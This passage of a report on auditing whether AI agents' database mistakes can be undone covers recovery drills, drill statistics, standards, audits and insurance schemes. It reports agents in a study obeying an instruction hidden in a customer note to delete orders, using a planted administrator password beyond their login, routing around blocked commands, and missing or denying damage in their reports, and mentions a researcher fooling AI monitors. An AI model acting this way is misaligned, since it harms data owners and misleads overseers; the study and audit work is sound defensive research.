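The drills did find one important failure. When the mistake was to create a superuser, an account with full control of the server, the account survived recovery on MySQL and MariaDB because the backup covered the application's data but not the server's accounts. PostgreSQL's method restored the whole server, which removed the account. No protected row was missing in any of these cases, so a tester who checked only the data would have passed all three databases. In the shop, an agent could use such an account to damage the orders again after staff had repaired them.

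The scripted mistakes also gave some evidence about prevention. Restricted logins blocked every attempt to delete a table but none of the mass updates. A filter for dangerous commands blocked all the mass updates, though the researchers had written the filter and the list of mistakes in the same week. Neither stopped a cleanup meant for test data from running on live data, because the login was allowed to use every command in it.

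### Mistakes made by real agents

In the second part of the study, AI agents worked on nine kinds of database in 9,468 trials. The tasks contained hazards that the instructions didn't mention. One task asked the agent to free up disk space, and another asked it to clean up the "staging" area, where developers test changes. Kaya and colleagues prepared no backups for these trials, so the results show how much a business could lose if it relied on the database's default settings.

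The table gives the share of trials that ended with a permanent loss of protected rows. Each figure comes from about 432 trials with four AI models. The two columns on the right leave out trials in which the agent destroyed only a spare copy of the orders table.

| Database | Any loss, default login | Any loss, restricted login | Originals lost, default login | Originals lost, restricted login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
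| Cassandra | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% |
| ClickHouse | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| MongoDB | 6.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| OpenSearch | 10.9% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| Kafka | 11.3% | 0% | 3.2% | 0% |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 0.2% | 11.1% | 0% |
| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 5.1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 6.9% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| SQLite | 15.5% | No user accounts | 6.0% | No user accounts |

On Cassandra, agents deleted protected rows in 14.4% of default trials, but none of that loss was permanent because Cassandra takes a snapshot before anyone empties or deletes a table. ClickHouse can also restore a deleted table, but by default only for 480 seconds (eight minutes). The researchers ran its recovery within seconds of the mistake. Staff who noticed ten minutes later could not have restored the table, so the 3.9% figure understates permanent loss for any business that takes longer than eight minutes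 to react.

More than half of the losses under default logins (215 of 392) affected only the spare copy of the orders. Most of these happened because the agent literally followed one task's instruction to remove everything not on a list, and the list left out the copy. A safety case might still have named that copy as the shop's means of recovery, which is another reason to keep backups under a separate identity.

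Restricted logins helped where they blocked the command that caused the loss. On Valkey, nearly all the losses of original rows came from commands that empty a whole database, which the restricted login couldn't run. Valkey's default figure was high partly because the researchers' layout connected every session to the live data first, so agents that meant to empty the staging area sometimes emptied the live one.

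On PostgreSQL and MySQL, restricted logins made almost no difference to the loss of original rows, because agents could still delete them individually. In the disk space task, agents that were blocked from emptying or deleting a table deleted rows from it instead in 6 of 36 paired trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL. At least a third of the losses on these databases occurred because some agents obeyed an instruction that the researchers had hidden in a customer support note, telling AI assistants to delete every cancelled order.

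The researchers also planted an administrator's password in one of the tables. In the 288 trials of the task designed to tempt agents with it, no agent used the password, but only because none found it. In 127 of those trials the agent guessed at administrator accounts, and the databases refused every guess. Across all 4,032 trials with restricted logins, including other tasks, agents saw the password in 106 and used it in 24, with one model accounting for 20 of the 24. In 18 cases the agent used it to change a table's structure as the user had requested, which its own login couldn't do. Two cases ended in permanent loss. So after an incident, staff need to change every password the agent could read, and a drill should check that the old ones no longer work. Restoring an old database wouldn't change those passwords and could bring a cancelled one back.

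Staff should also start a recovery by comparing the database with its earlier state, as Kaya and colleagues recommend, rather than by asking the agent what it did. In at least 20% of the 739 trials with damage, the agent left no usable account of it, usually because it ran out of turns before writing a report. In at least 4% of the reports that agents did write, the agent missed or denied the damage.

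The researchers caution that they tested small models that run on a laptop, not the most capable models or commercial products, so the loss rates are weak evidence about the agents that a large developer would deploy. They also note that loss varied about as much between models as between databases, from 3.0% to 16.8% under default logins. The models struggled to use three of the databases, finishing between 8% and 26% of the routine tasks on Valkey, Kafka and MongoDB, so a more skilled agent might do more or less damage there. The researchers added the recovery tests for Cassandra and ClickHouse and the separate count of original rows after seeing their first results. No human independently checked the automatic scoring.

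The number of independent trials was also far smaller than the total. Each database had only 36 task versions, based on 12 templates, and the researchers ran each version three times with every model. All three runs had the same outcome 94% to 96% of the time. A developer who reports hundreds of successful drills may have the same problem.

### How many drills are enough

Suppose that recovery fails with probability p each time, and that drills are independent. The chance that n drills in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with n successes, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

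p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound. It is the same calculation as for the 300 actions that a tester plants in a log.

| Drills with no failures | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A team that has run a successful drill every month for a year can't rule out that recovery fails about one time in five. For larger numbers of drills, 3 divided by the number of drills is a close estimate of the highest failure rate the team can't rule out.

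The shop's earlier estimate of remaining harm assumed that staff notice and undo 95% of wrong edits in time. To support that figure at this level of confidence, the shop would need 59 drills without a failure, each testing whether staff notice the wrong edit as well as whether they can undo it. With only 12 such drills, the share could be as low as 78%. The harm left by edits could then be 155 instead of 35, and the shop's total 300 instead of 180. These higher figures are upper limits, not predictions, but the burden of proof is on the developer.

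Failed drills have to stay in the count. If one of the 59 drills fails, the upper bound rises from 5% to about 8%, and getting back to 5% would take 93 drills in total with only that one failure. Fixing the fault doesn't justify dropping the failed drill and keeping the successes, because the fix also changes the procedure and the earlier successes are evidence about the old one. It is cleaner to start a new count after any substantial repair.

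### Why easy drills prove less

The formula assumes that each drill is a new, random example of the errors the shop will face. If staff restore the same small table from last night's backup every month, the twelfth success adds little evidence to the first. A script that always does the same thing will usually get the same result, so 299 successful runs don't show that the failure rate for any other kind of error is below 1%.

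Choosing easy cases does more harm to the estimate than repeating them. Suppose that 70% of the agent's real errors are single wrong edits that staff notice the same day, and the other 30% are spread over several days and mixed with later work. The shop runs 299 drills without a failure, all of the easy kind. It can conclude that recovery from easy errors fails at most 1% of the time. It has learned nothing about the others, so the overall failure rate could be as high as

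0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 100% = 30.7%

The shop would learn more from three harder drills than from another hundred easy ones. In one, the error could be three days old, so that the last few backups all contain it. In another, the agent could have deleted the backup that staff are supposed to load. The third could take place on a Saturday with the usual weekend staff, or after customers have changed half of the damaged orders. The shop could draw scenarios at random from a list of past errors and near misses, so that people can't pick the ones they expect to pass, and reserve a share of the drills for rare but severe scenarios.

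Few businesses have time for 59 drills that each take several people an afternoon. Software could do part of the work by loading the latest backup onto a spare machine every night, counting the rows and comparing the hashes, which would give 299 results in about ten months. Those results would support the claim that the copies open and are complete. They wouldn't be fully independent, since the same fault in the checking software could hide a problem every night. They also wouldn't show that a new employee can find the right backup and repair 40 orders without erasing the rest. The shop should therefore report automatic restores and staffed drills separately, each with its own upper bound.

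### What current standards require

Existing standards already require organisations to test their backups. SP 800-53, a widely used catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST, sets stricter requirements for systems where a failure would do more harm. For systems with a moderate or high potential impact, myctrl.tools' *CP-9(1) Testing For Reliability And Integrity* requires organisations to test backups at a frequency they choose. One suggested method is to retrieve a random sample of files and compare their contents with the originals. For high-impact systems, myctrl.tools' *CP-9(2) Test Restoration Using Sampling* also requires organisations to restore selected functions from a sample of backups. They can set the sample size by how much assurance they need, for example by using the formula above. Another control for high-impact systems, which Open Security Architecture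 reproduces, requires the ability to restore components within a set time from protected copies in a known, working state.

Controls Assessment Specification describes a similar test in *11.5*. Staff restore a sample of backups to a temporary location, count how many work properly, and record how many months have passed since the last test. This method relies on the organisation knowing what a properly working restored backup looks like. If an agent has been making subtle mistakes for a week, a restored database may open, pass its checks and still contain hundreds of wrong postcodes.

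In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to test their recovery procedures periodically (Advisera, *Article 12*). A firm that restores data on its own systems must use systems that are physically and logically separate from the "source" system. It is unclear whether "source" means the live system or the one that stores the backup, and the EU's insurance supervisor, when asked, replied that the term has no definition (EIOPA, *DORA038*). For an agent deployment, it is safest to keep the restored system separate from both, since a faulty agent may have had access to either.

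The more detailed rules come closer to a good drill. According to Springlex (2024), tests must use "severe but plausible scenarios", and larger firms must practise switching over to their backups. The tests must also be designed to challenge the assumptions behind the recovery plan. A drill in which the agent has already deleted the main backup would do that, but a routine restore of last night's copy wouldn't. The tests must include any computer services that outside companies provide. PocketOS and DataTalks.Club would have benefited from such a test, because each depended on a hosting company's copy that it couldn't load itself.

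Smaller financial firms follow simplified rules. Under the official text on EUR-Lex, they must test their backup and restoration measures regularly and use what they learn to update their risk assessment and staff training. Advisera's *Article 40* requires them to test backup and restore procedures at least once a year, or whenever they make a major change to their continuity plan.

A yearly test is far better than none because it can reveal that a backup has been unreadable for months, but it is very weak statistical evidence. After one success, the upper bound on the failure rate is 95%, and after five successes in five years it is still 45%. By then, most of those tests will have involved an agent that the developer has since replaced. A developer that relies on recovery in its safety case would need to run drills much more often than these rules require, and again after each change to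 what the agent can access.

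## How auditors can check the claim for themselves

Even if the shop ran 59 successful drills and wrote a report on each, an outsider would still have to trust the people who wrote the reports. Auditors will need less of that trust if they prefer evidence the developer had less chance to influence and run some of the tests themselves.

### Ranking evidence by how much it relies on the developer

| Evidence | Example from the shop | What the auditor still takes on trust |
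|---|---|---|
| A statement | A manager says that staff can restore the orders in four hours | Everything |
| A written procedure | A checklist for loading the nightly backup | The steps work, and staff follow them |
| A record of a past test | A report on March's drill | The report is accurate, nobody left out failed drills, and nothing important has changed since March |
| A test the auditor watches | Staff load last night's backup while the auditor times them | The case is typical, and staff didn't make special preparations |
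| A test the auditor designs and starts without notice | On a Saturday, the auditor asks for the orders as they stood 11 days ago | The systems in the test are the ones customers use |

A safety case that rests on statements and procedures risks becoming what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what everyone already wanted to believe.

The quality of records of past tests depends on who made them. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) sorts records of agents' actions and recoveries into four levels. The best are records that anyone can check against public data. Next come records signed by an outside provider, then records signed by the operator's own software, and finally the account of the person making a claim. By this standard, a hosting company's record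 of a restore ranks above the shop's own.

Although a surprise restore ranks highly as a test, one success is very little evidence of how often recovery fails, as the drill formula showed. Surprise tests are more useful for checking the developer's larger set of records. Suppose the shop has records of 59 successful drills, but staff couldn't repeat a fifth of them. If the auditor picks ten at random and asks staff to repeat them, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 90%.

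### A test for each subclaim

The table gives a test for each of the six subclaims behind "staff can undo the agent's mistakes in time to limit harm".

| Subclaim | Usual assertion | Auditor's test | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer knows all of the agent's effects | "We've listed what every tool does" | Run typical requests in a test copy and record every change and connection | A change or connection that isn't on the list |
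| The agent cannot destroy the means of recovery | "The agent has no access to backups" | Try to delete a decoy backup with every credential the agent can read | The decoy changes or disappears |
| The record of the agent's actions is trustworthy | "Our log is tamper-evident" | Remove an entry from a copy of the log, recalculate the hashes, and give it to whoever normally checks the log | The checker accepts it |
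| People notice errors within the undo window | "Staff review the agent's work" | Put wrong addresses on orders that belong to the auditor | Staff miss more of them than the safety case allows |
| Recovery works | "We back up every night" | Ask without notice for the data from a date the auditor chose | The copy is missing, incomplete or late |
| Later legitimate work survives | "We only restore what was damaged" | Change some of the same orders legitimately after the planted error | A legitimate change is gone after the repair |

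Before the test starts, the auditor and the developer should agree on what result would refute the claim. Otherwise, if the target is to restore the system within four hours and the restore takes six, the developer could say afterwards that the target didn't apply on weekends.

### An audit of the shop

Suppose the shop's safety case claims that staff can restore all but the last day's orders within four hours, and that they notice and undo 95% of wrong edits in time. One director knows about this month's audit and has agreed on what the auditor may touch and how to stop a test, but the staff on duty don't know about it. All the results below are invented.

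The auditor starts by secretly picking a random night, say the 12th, as the recovery point. On the 12th, testers place 20 orders through the website under ordinary names, and on the 13th they place 20 more. A genuine backup from the night of the 12th will contain the first 20 orders and none of the later ones. If that night's backup had failed and somebody supplied a newer copy with the date changed, the later orders would expose the substitution.

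On the afternoon of the 13th, the auditor logs in as the agent, on the machine where the agent runs. They check that the account is the one that made the agent's real edits that morning, because the shop could have supplied a login with fewer permissions. They then put a wrong address on each of the first 20 orders. The old and new addresses all belong to the auditor, so no customer loses a parcel. Testers add delivery notes to ten of these orders and, as real customers would, report any wrong address the shop shows them.

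Staff correct 14 of the 20 addresses before the courier collects the parcels, but the other six errors get through. Staff keep every delivery note, so the later work survives. If they really caught 95% of such errors, six or more out of 20 would get through in about three of every 10,000 tests. If they actually catch 70% of all wrong edits, the shop's estimate of the remaining harm rises from 180 to 355.

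The auditor also tries to delete a decoy backup, using the agent's login and three other credentials from files the agent can read. The decoy survives, but one of the credentials can cut the retention period for backups from 30 days to one, so the agent could destroy the older copies indirectly.

An auditor has taken the agent's place before. According to a June progress report from METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies AI risks, one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's agents. Acting in place of a model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempts almost immediately.

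Next, the auditor checks the log. With the shop's written permission, they get the latest hashes from the outside witness, a list of the week's refunds from the bank, and a list of the week's emails from the mail provider. They collect these directly because the shop could edit anything it passed along. The hashes match, and all of the auditor's own edits and attempts are in the log. The log and the mail provider both show 250 emails, but the bank shows 51 refunds and the log shows 50. The shop thinks an employee issued the extra refund from the agent's account. Nobody can confirm this, so the auditor reports the refund as unexplained.

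At 10 a.m. on Saturday the 23rd, the auditor asks the staff on duty to rebuild the shop on a spare system as it stood on the night of the 12th. The data is ready after three hours and ten minutes and includes the right 20 marked orders. But the rebuilt shop can't print a courier label because the courier's key has changed, and staff need until 3:30 p.m. to fix that. The shop has met its four-hour target for restoring data but missed it for restoring a working service, which took five and a half hours.

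The audit report should also list what the auditor couldn't test. Nobody knows whether customers would return mistaken refunds, whether the model's supplier could still provide last month's version, or what the courier's software did with the wrong addresses. Since the burden of proof is on the developer, the shop should either narrow its claim or count these errors as unrecovered. Its safety case assumed that 80% of wrong refunds could be recovered. Changing that to 0% raises the remaining harm from 355 to 435, so recovery would remove about 53% of the expected harm instead of the 81% the shop first calculated.

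### Four levels of assurance

This kind of audit needs access that most outside reviewers don't get. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which express how confident an auditor can be in their conclusions about an AI company. The dates below are the paper's estimates from January 2026. The last column assigns the recovery tests to levels by the access they would need.

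| Level | Length | Main access | When feasible | Recovery tests that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, through its programming interface; written statements; interviews with key staff | Now | Reading procedures and drill records |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months or longer | Some of the system's internal workings; samples of logs; full safety cases; past incidents; staff from several teams | Early to mid-2026 | Watching drills, repeating a sample of past ones, attempting forbidden writes |
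| AAL-3, high | Several years | Complete access to the models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Possibly early 2027 | Drills the auditor designs, and continuous checks on backups and permissions |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the company, inspections at short notice, and several independent audit teams | Possibly late 2027 | Unannounced drills, with logs checked against outside witnesses |

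At AAL-1, auditors largely accept the company's statements. At AAL-2, they can catch sloppiness, cherry-picked test results, and gaps between policy and practice, but they still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. AAL-3 should expose most concealment. Only AAL-4 is meant to withstand a company that cheats at every opportunity. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

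The top levels are difficult mainly because they cover a whole company. An AAL-4 auditor would have to detect a secret training run, which may require checking the company's chips. A surprise restore of one deployment doesn't require that, and the shop could permit one now. The audit would still fall short of AAL-4, because the company might run another agent that the auditor never hears about. But the immaturity of AAL-4 is no reason for a developer to refuse a surprise restore.

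Access seems to be improving. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave METR more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier evaluations.

### What published reviews have found

The published reviews of AI companies' safety arguments concern what models could or would do. None set out to test a reversibility claim, but they still indicate what an auditor is likely to find.

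For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues spent about four person-months reviewing the argument that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. They praised the safety case's clear structure and the decision to publish the tests. But it didn't define "severe harm", and it didn't specify whether "the model" included its memory, tools and guardrails, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. A reversibility claim can be just as vague. If the shop doesn't specify whether "the agent" includes its saved notes, an auditor can't tell whether a rollback that leaves the notes in place has succeeded.

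The reviewers also tested the reasoning by looking for counterexamples. The safety case assumed that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, so an AI would need exceptional stealth to do so. Barrett and colleagues found two accidents that contradict this, and nobody was hiding anything in either. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Knight Capital's accident is also a useful counterexample for reversibility claims, because a four-hour recovery target doesn't help when most of the damage occurs in the first 45 minutes.

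METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. For a 2025 pilot, METR (2025) received the unredacted drafts and obtained further evidence from Anthropic in writing and in conversation. These exchanges changed both the report and the review and probably improved the argument, but much of the new evidence still came from the developer. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, found that the report generally represented its evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places.

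METR (2026) was more critical of Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's May review found that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support this conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and the summary counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, because its own evaluations and the lack of public reports of such automation supported it.

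An auditor of a reversibility claim would seldom have that kind of independent support. Outsiders can judge a model's abilities by using it, but they can't see whether a company's backups can be opened. A lack of public reports of failed restores is also weak evidence that backups work, since most companies rarely attempt a restore. It is therefore harder to make up for a weak argument about recovery with outside evidence, and the auditor has more reason to run a test.

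### Making missing evidence count against the developer

An auditor who asks for a log may learn that it no longer exists. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, propose a scheme in which the company providing the agent would pay for that. Suppose the company promises the shop that the agent will email only addresses on the customer list. The scheme works as follows:

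1. The provider writes the promise as a rule that a program can check and deposits money in a contract on a public blockchain, where nobody can alter the rule.
2. Software records each tool call. After every record, it sends the user a signed hash of everything so far.
3. A user who believes the agent has broken the promise files a claim and puts down a smaller deposit, to discourage false claims.
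4. The provider has three days to give the full record to an independent verifier. If the record shows a violation, the user gets a fixed payment.
5. If the record is missing or doesn't match the hashes, the user also gets the payment, as if the violation had been proved.

Under the last rule, a company gains nothing by losing an embarrassing log. The rule doesn't require a blockchain. Brundage and colleagues recommend something similar for audits. If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors already do.

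The scheme can enforce only promises that a program can check from the records. Hua and colleagues tested it on 709 agent runs that contained violations and detected 63.6% of them. The detection rate was above 90% for attacks with a specific goal, such as sending money to a particular account. In simulated airline and retail customer service, the setting closest to the shop, it was 16% to 19%, largely because customers gave permission in ordinary conversation that the program couldn't interpret. When Hua and colleagues had the agent record permissions in a fixed format, the customer service rates rose to between 58% and 63%, and the overall rate to 79.8%. False alarms occurred in 6.7% of the runs without violations before this change and in 7.4% after it.

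The scheme also covers only what a tool call records, so it can confirm that a user approved a particular command but not what the command did to the files. It relies on the provider having installed the recording software honestly, which an auditor would have to check.

Insurance of this kind pays out when rules are broken, whether or not anyone can undo the damage. Bindschaedler and colleagues designed a related scheme, Recourse, that covers recovery itself. Before an agent may take a certain type of action, its operator must set out which data the action can affect, how staff or software will recover it, what evidence will count, and the maximum payout. The operator must also lock up enough money to pay. If the action goes wrong, recovery comes first and the money covers the remaining loss. Without a valid record of the recovery by the deadline, the money stays locked until an arbitrator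 or a default rule settles the claim. Recourse excludes leaked data and irreversible transfers because nobody can reliably limit the loss beforehand.

In tests with artificial failures on a PostgreSQL database, Recourse reduced the share of uncompensated harm by about 50 percentage points compared with permission checks and ordinary recovery alone. This figure measures money paid, not data restored. An ordinary escrow account with the same payout rules performed equally well, so a developer could get most of the benefit from a contract and a trusted third party. Still, a reversibility claim is much more testable than "we can roll it back" when the operator has to fill in those fields and lock up its own money.

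### Objections from developers

A developer could reasonably worry that an auditor will break something. Auditors can avoid most of this risk by testing on decoy backups and their own orders, and by restoring onto spare machines. They can run the more destructive tests offline. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt 96 reported agent incidents in closed test environments, each with a matching version that lacked the suspected cause. In their copy of the Replit incident, the project's tests used the live database. Current models wiped that database's rows in about half of the sessions, but in none of the 15 sessions where the tests used a temporary database.

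An auditor could start a restore drill from such a damaged copy. But the copy can't show whether the live system has the same permissions, so the attempts to delete a decoy still have to be made on the live system.

Confidentiality is a weaker objection to recovery tests than to many other tests. A restored backup contains customers' names and addresses, but the auditor only needs to find the 40 marked orders and compare hashes and row counts. They can do this at the shop's office, on the shop's computer, under a confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements, modelled on the closed rooms in which companies share secrets before a merger. They add that the company shouldn't be able to watch or influence the tests. If the shop's staff can see which orders the auditor searches for, they can work out which ones to repair.

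Staff might also rehearse, and if weekly practice makes them fast at restoring orders, the auditor should count that in the shop's favour. Rehearsal is a problem if the demonstration works only for the case staff have practised. An auditor can guard against this by choosing the date, the type of error and the people on duty at random, and by telling staff about the drill only when it begins.

The objection that the developer pays the auditor is harder to answer. A contract can forbid payment that depends on the result, but an auditor who wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues want the industry to find payment models that avoid this dependence. They also note that other professions often treat a client that provides 10% to 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to the firm's independence, a limit that may be hard to meet when there are so few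 frontier AI companies. Recovery tests leave less room for leniency than most audits, because a result such as "40 of 40 orders, five and a half hours" is a measurement that a second auditor can check by repeating the test. A lenient auditor could still choose easy tests, which is another reason to draw them at random and publish the method.

### When a finding expires

An audit describes the system on the day of the test. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding should list the conditions it depends on and should lapse, or drop to a lower level, when one of them changes. Barrett and colleagues found no such list in the Google DeepMind case, although the company was working to improve some of the abilities that the case said the model lacked. The shop will likewise keep giving its agent new tools to make it more useful.

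These changes should trigger a retest:

| Change | What may no longer be true | Test to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool or wider permission | The list of effects is complete | Record every change and connection in a test copy |
| A new account, key or role | The agent can't damage backups or logs | Search for credentials and attack the decoys |
| A new model, prompt or framework release | Staff recognise the agent's errors, and tasks resume safely | Plant errors, then crash and resume a task |
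| A change to the database, backup settings or hosting plan | Copies are complete, load in time and last long enough | Restore from a random date |
| More copies of the agent, or a much higher workload | The log is complete, and staff can repair the damage in time | Plant actions at the busiest rate |
| A new bank, courier or mail provider | Outsiders will cooperate and supply records | Check the contract and compare records |
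| New staff on duty | People can follow the procedure | Run an unannounced drill |
| A real incident or failed recovery | Any subclaim that the failure calls into question | Repeat that subclaim's test after the repair |

A full audit after every change would be impractical for an agent that changes weekly, and Brundage and colleagues warn against overreacting. Software can repeat simple tests, such as trying to delete a decoy or checking the log for gaps, after every change. Wang and colleagues estimate that rerunning their rebuilt incidents on a new model costs between $0.54 and $47, so cost is not a good reason to skip that step. Drills that take several people an afternoon can wait for larger changes.

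Findings also need a fixed expiry date, because some changes, such as the slow growth of a database, go unnoticed.

### What current law requires

Three American states have passed safety laws for the largest AI developers. The laws apply mainly to companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, so they don't cover the shop.

| Requirement | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
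|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Make no materially false statements about following the framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Show that recovery works | No | No | No |

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* list almost the same topics for the framework, including risk thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments, protecting model weights and responding to critical incidents. None of the duties listed in these laws mentions backups, rollback or recovery tests. Incident response comes closest, but an agent deleting a company's orders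 would rarely count as a critical incident. An incident generally counts as critical only if it involves death or injury, a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

Illinois is the only one of the three to require annual audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's earlier drafts included them but the final law doesn't. Outside review is therefore still mostly optional. For example, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but hadn't done so, according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

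The Illinois audit could still cover recovery indirectly, because developers must comply with their own frameworks and the auditor must check that they do. If a framework promised that staff could reverse an agent's actions within four hours, the auditor would have to check that promise. A false promise could also lead to a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, unless the developer made it reasonably and in good faith. This gives cautious developers a reason to leave recovery out of their frameworks.

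It is also unclear how thoroughly an Illinois auditor could test such a promise. The law gives auditors access to "all materials reasonably necessary", which covers drill records but may not include the right to log in as an agent or start a surprise restore. Developers may also require the auditor to work on their premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. But the report must describe the auditor's methods and the information the auditor used, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days. Unless the developer redacts the methods, readers can see whether the auditor restored anything or only reviewed documents.
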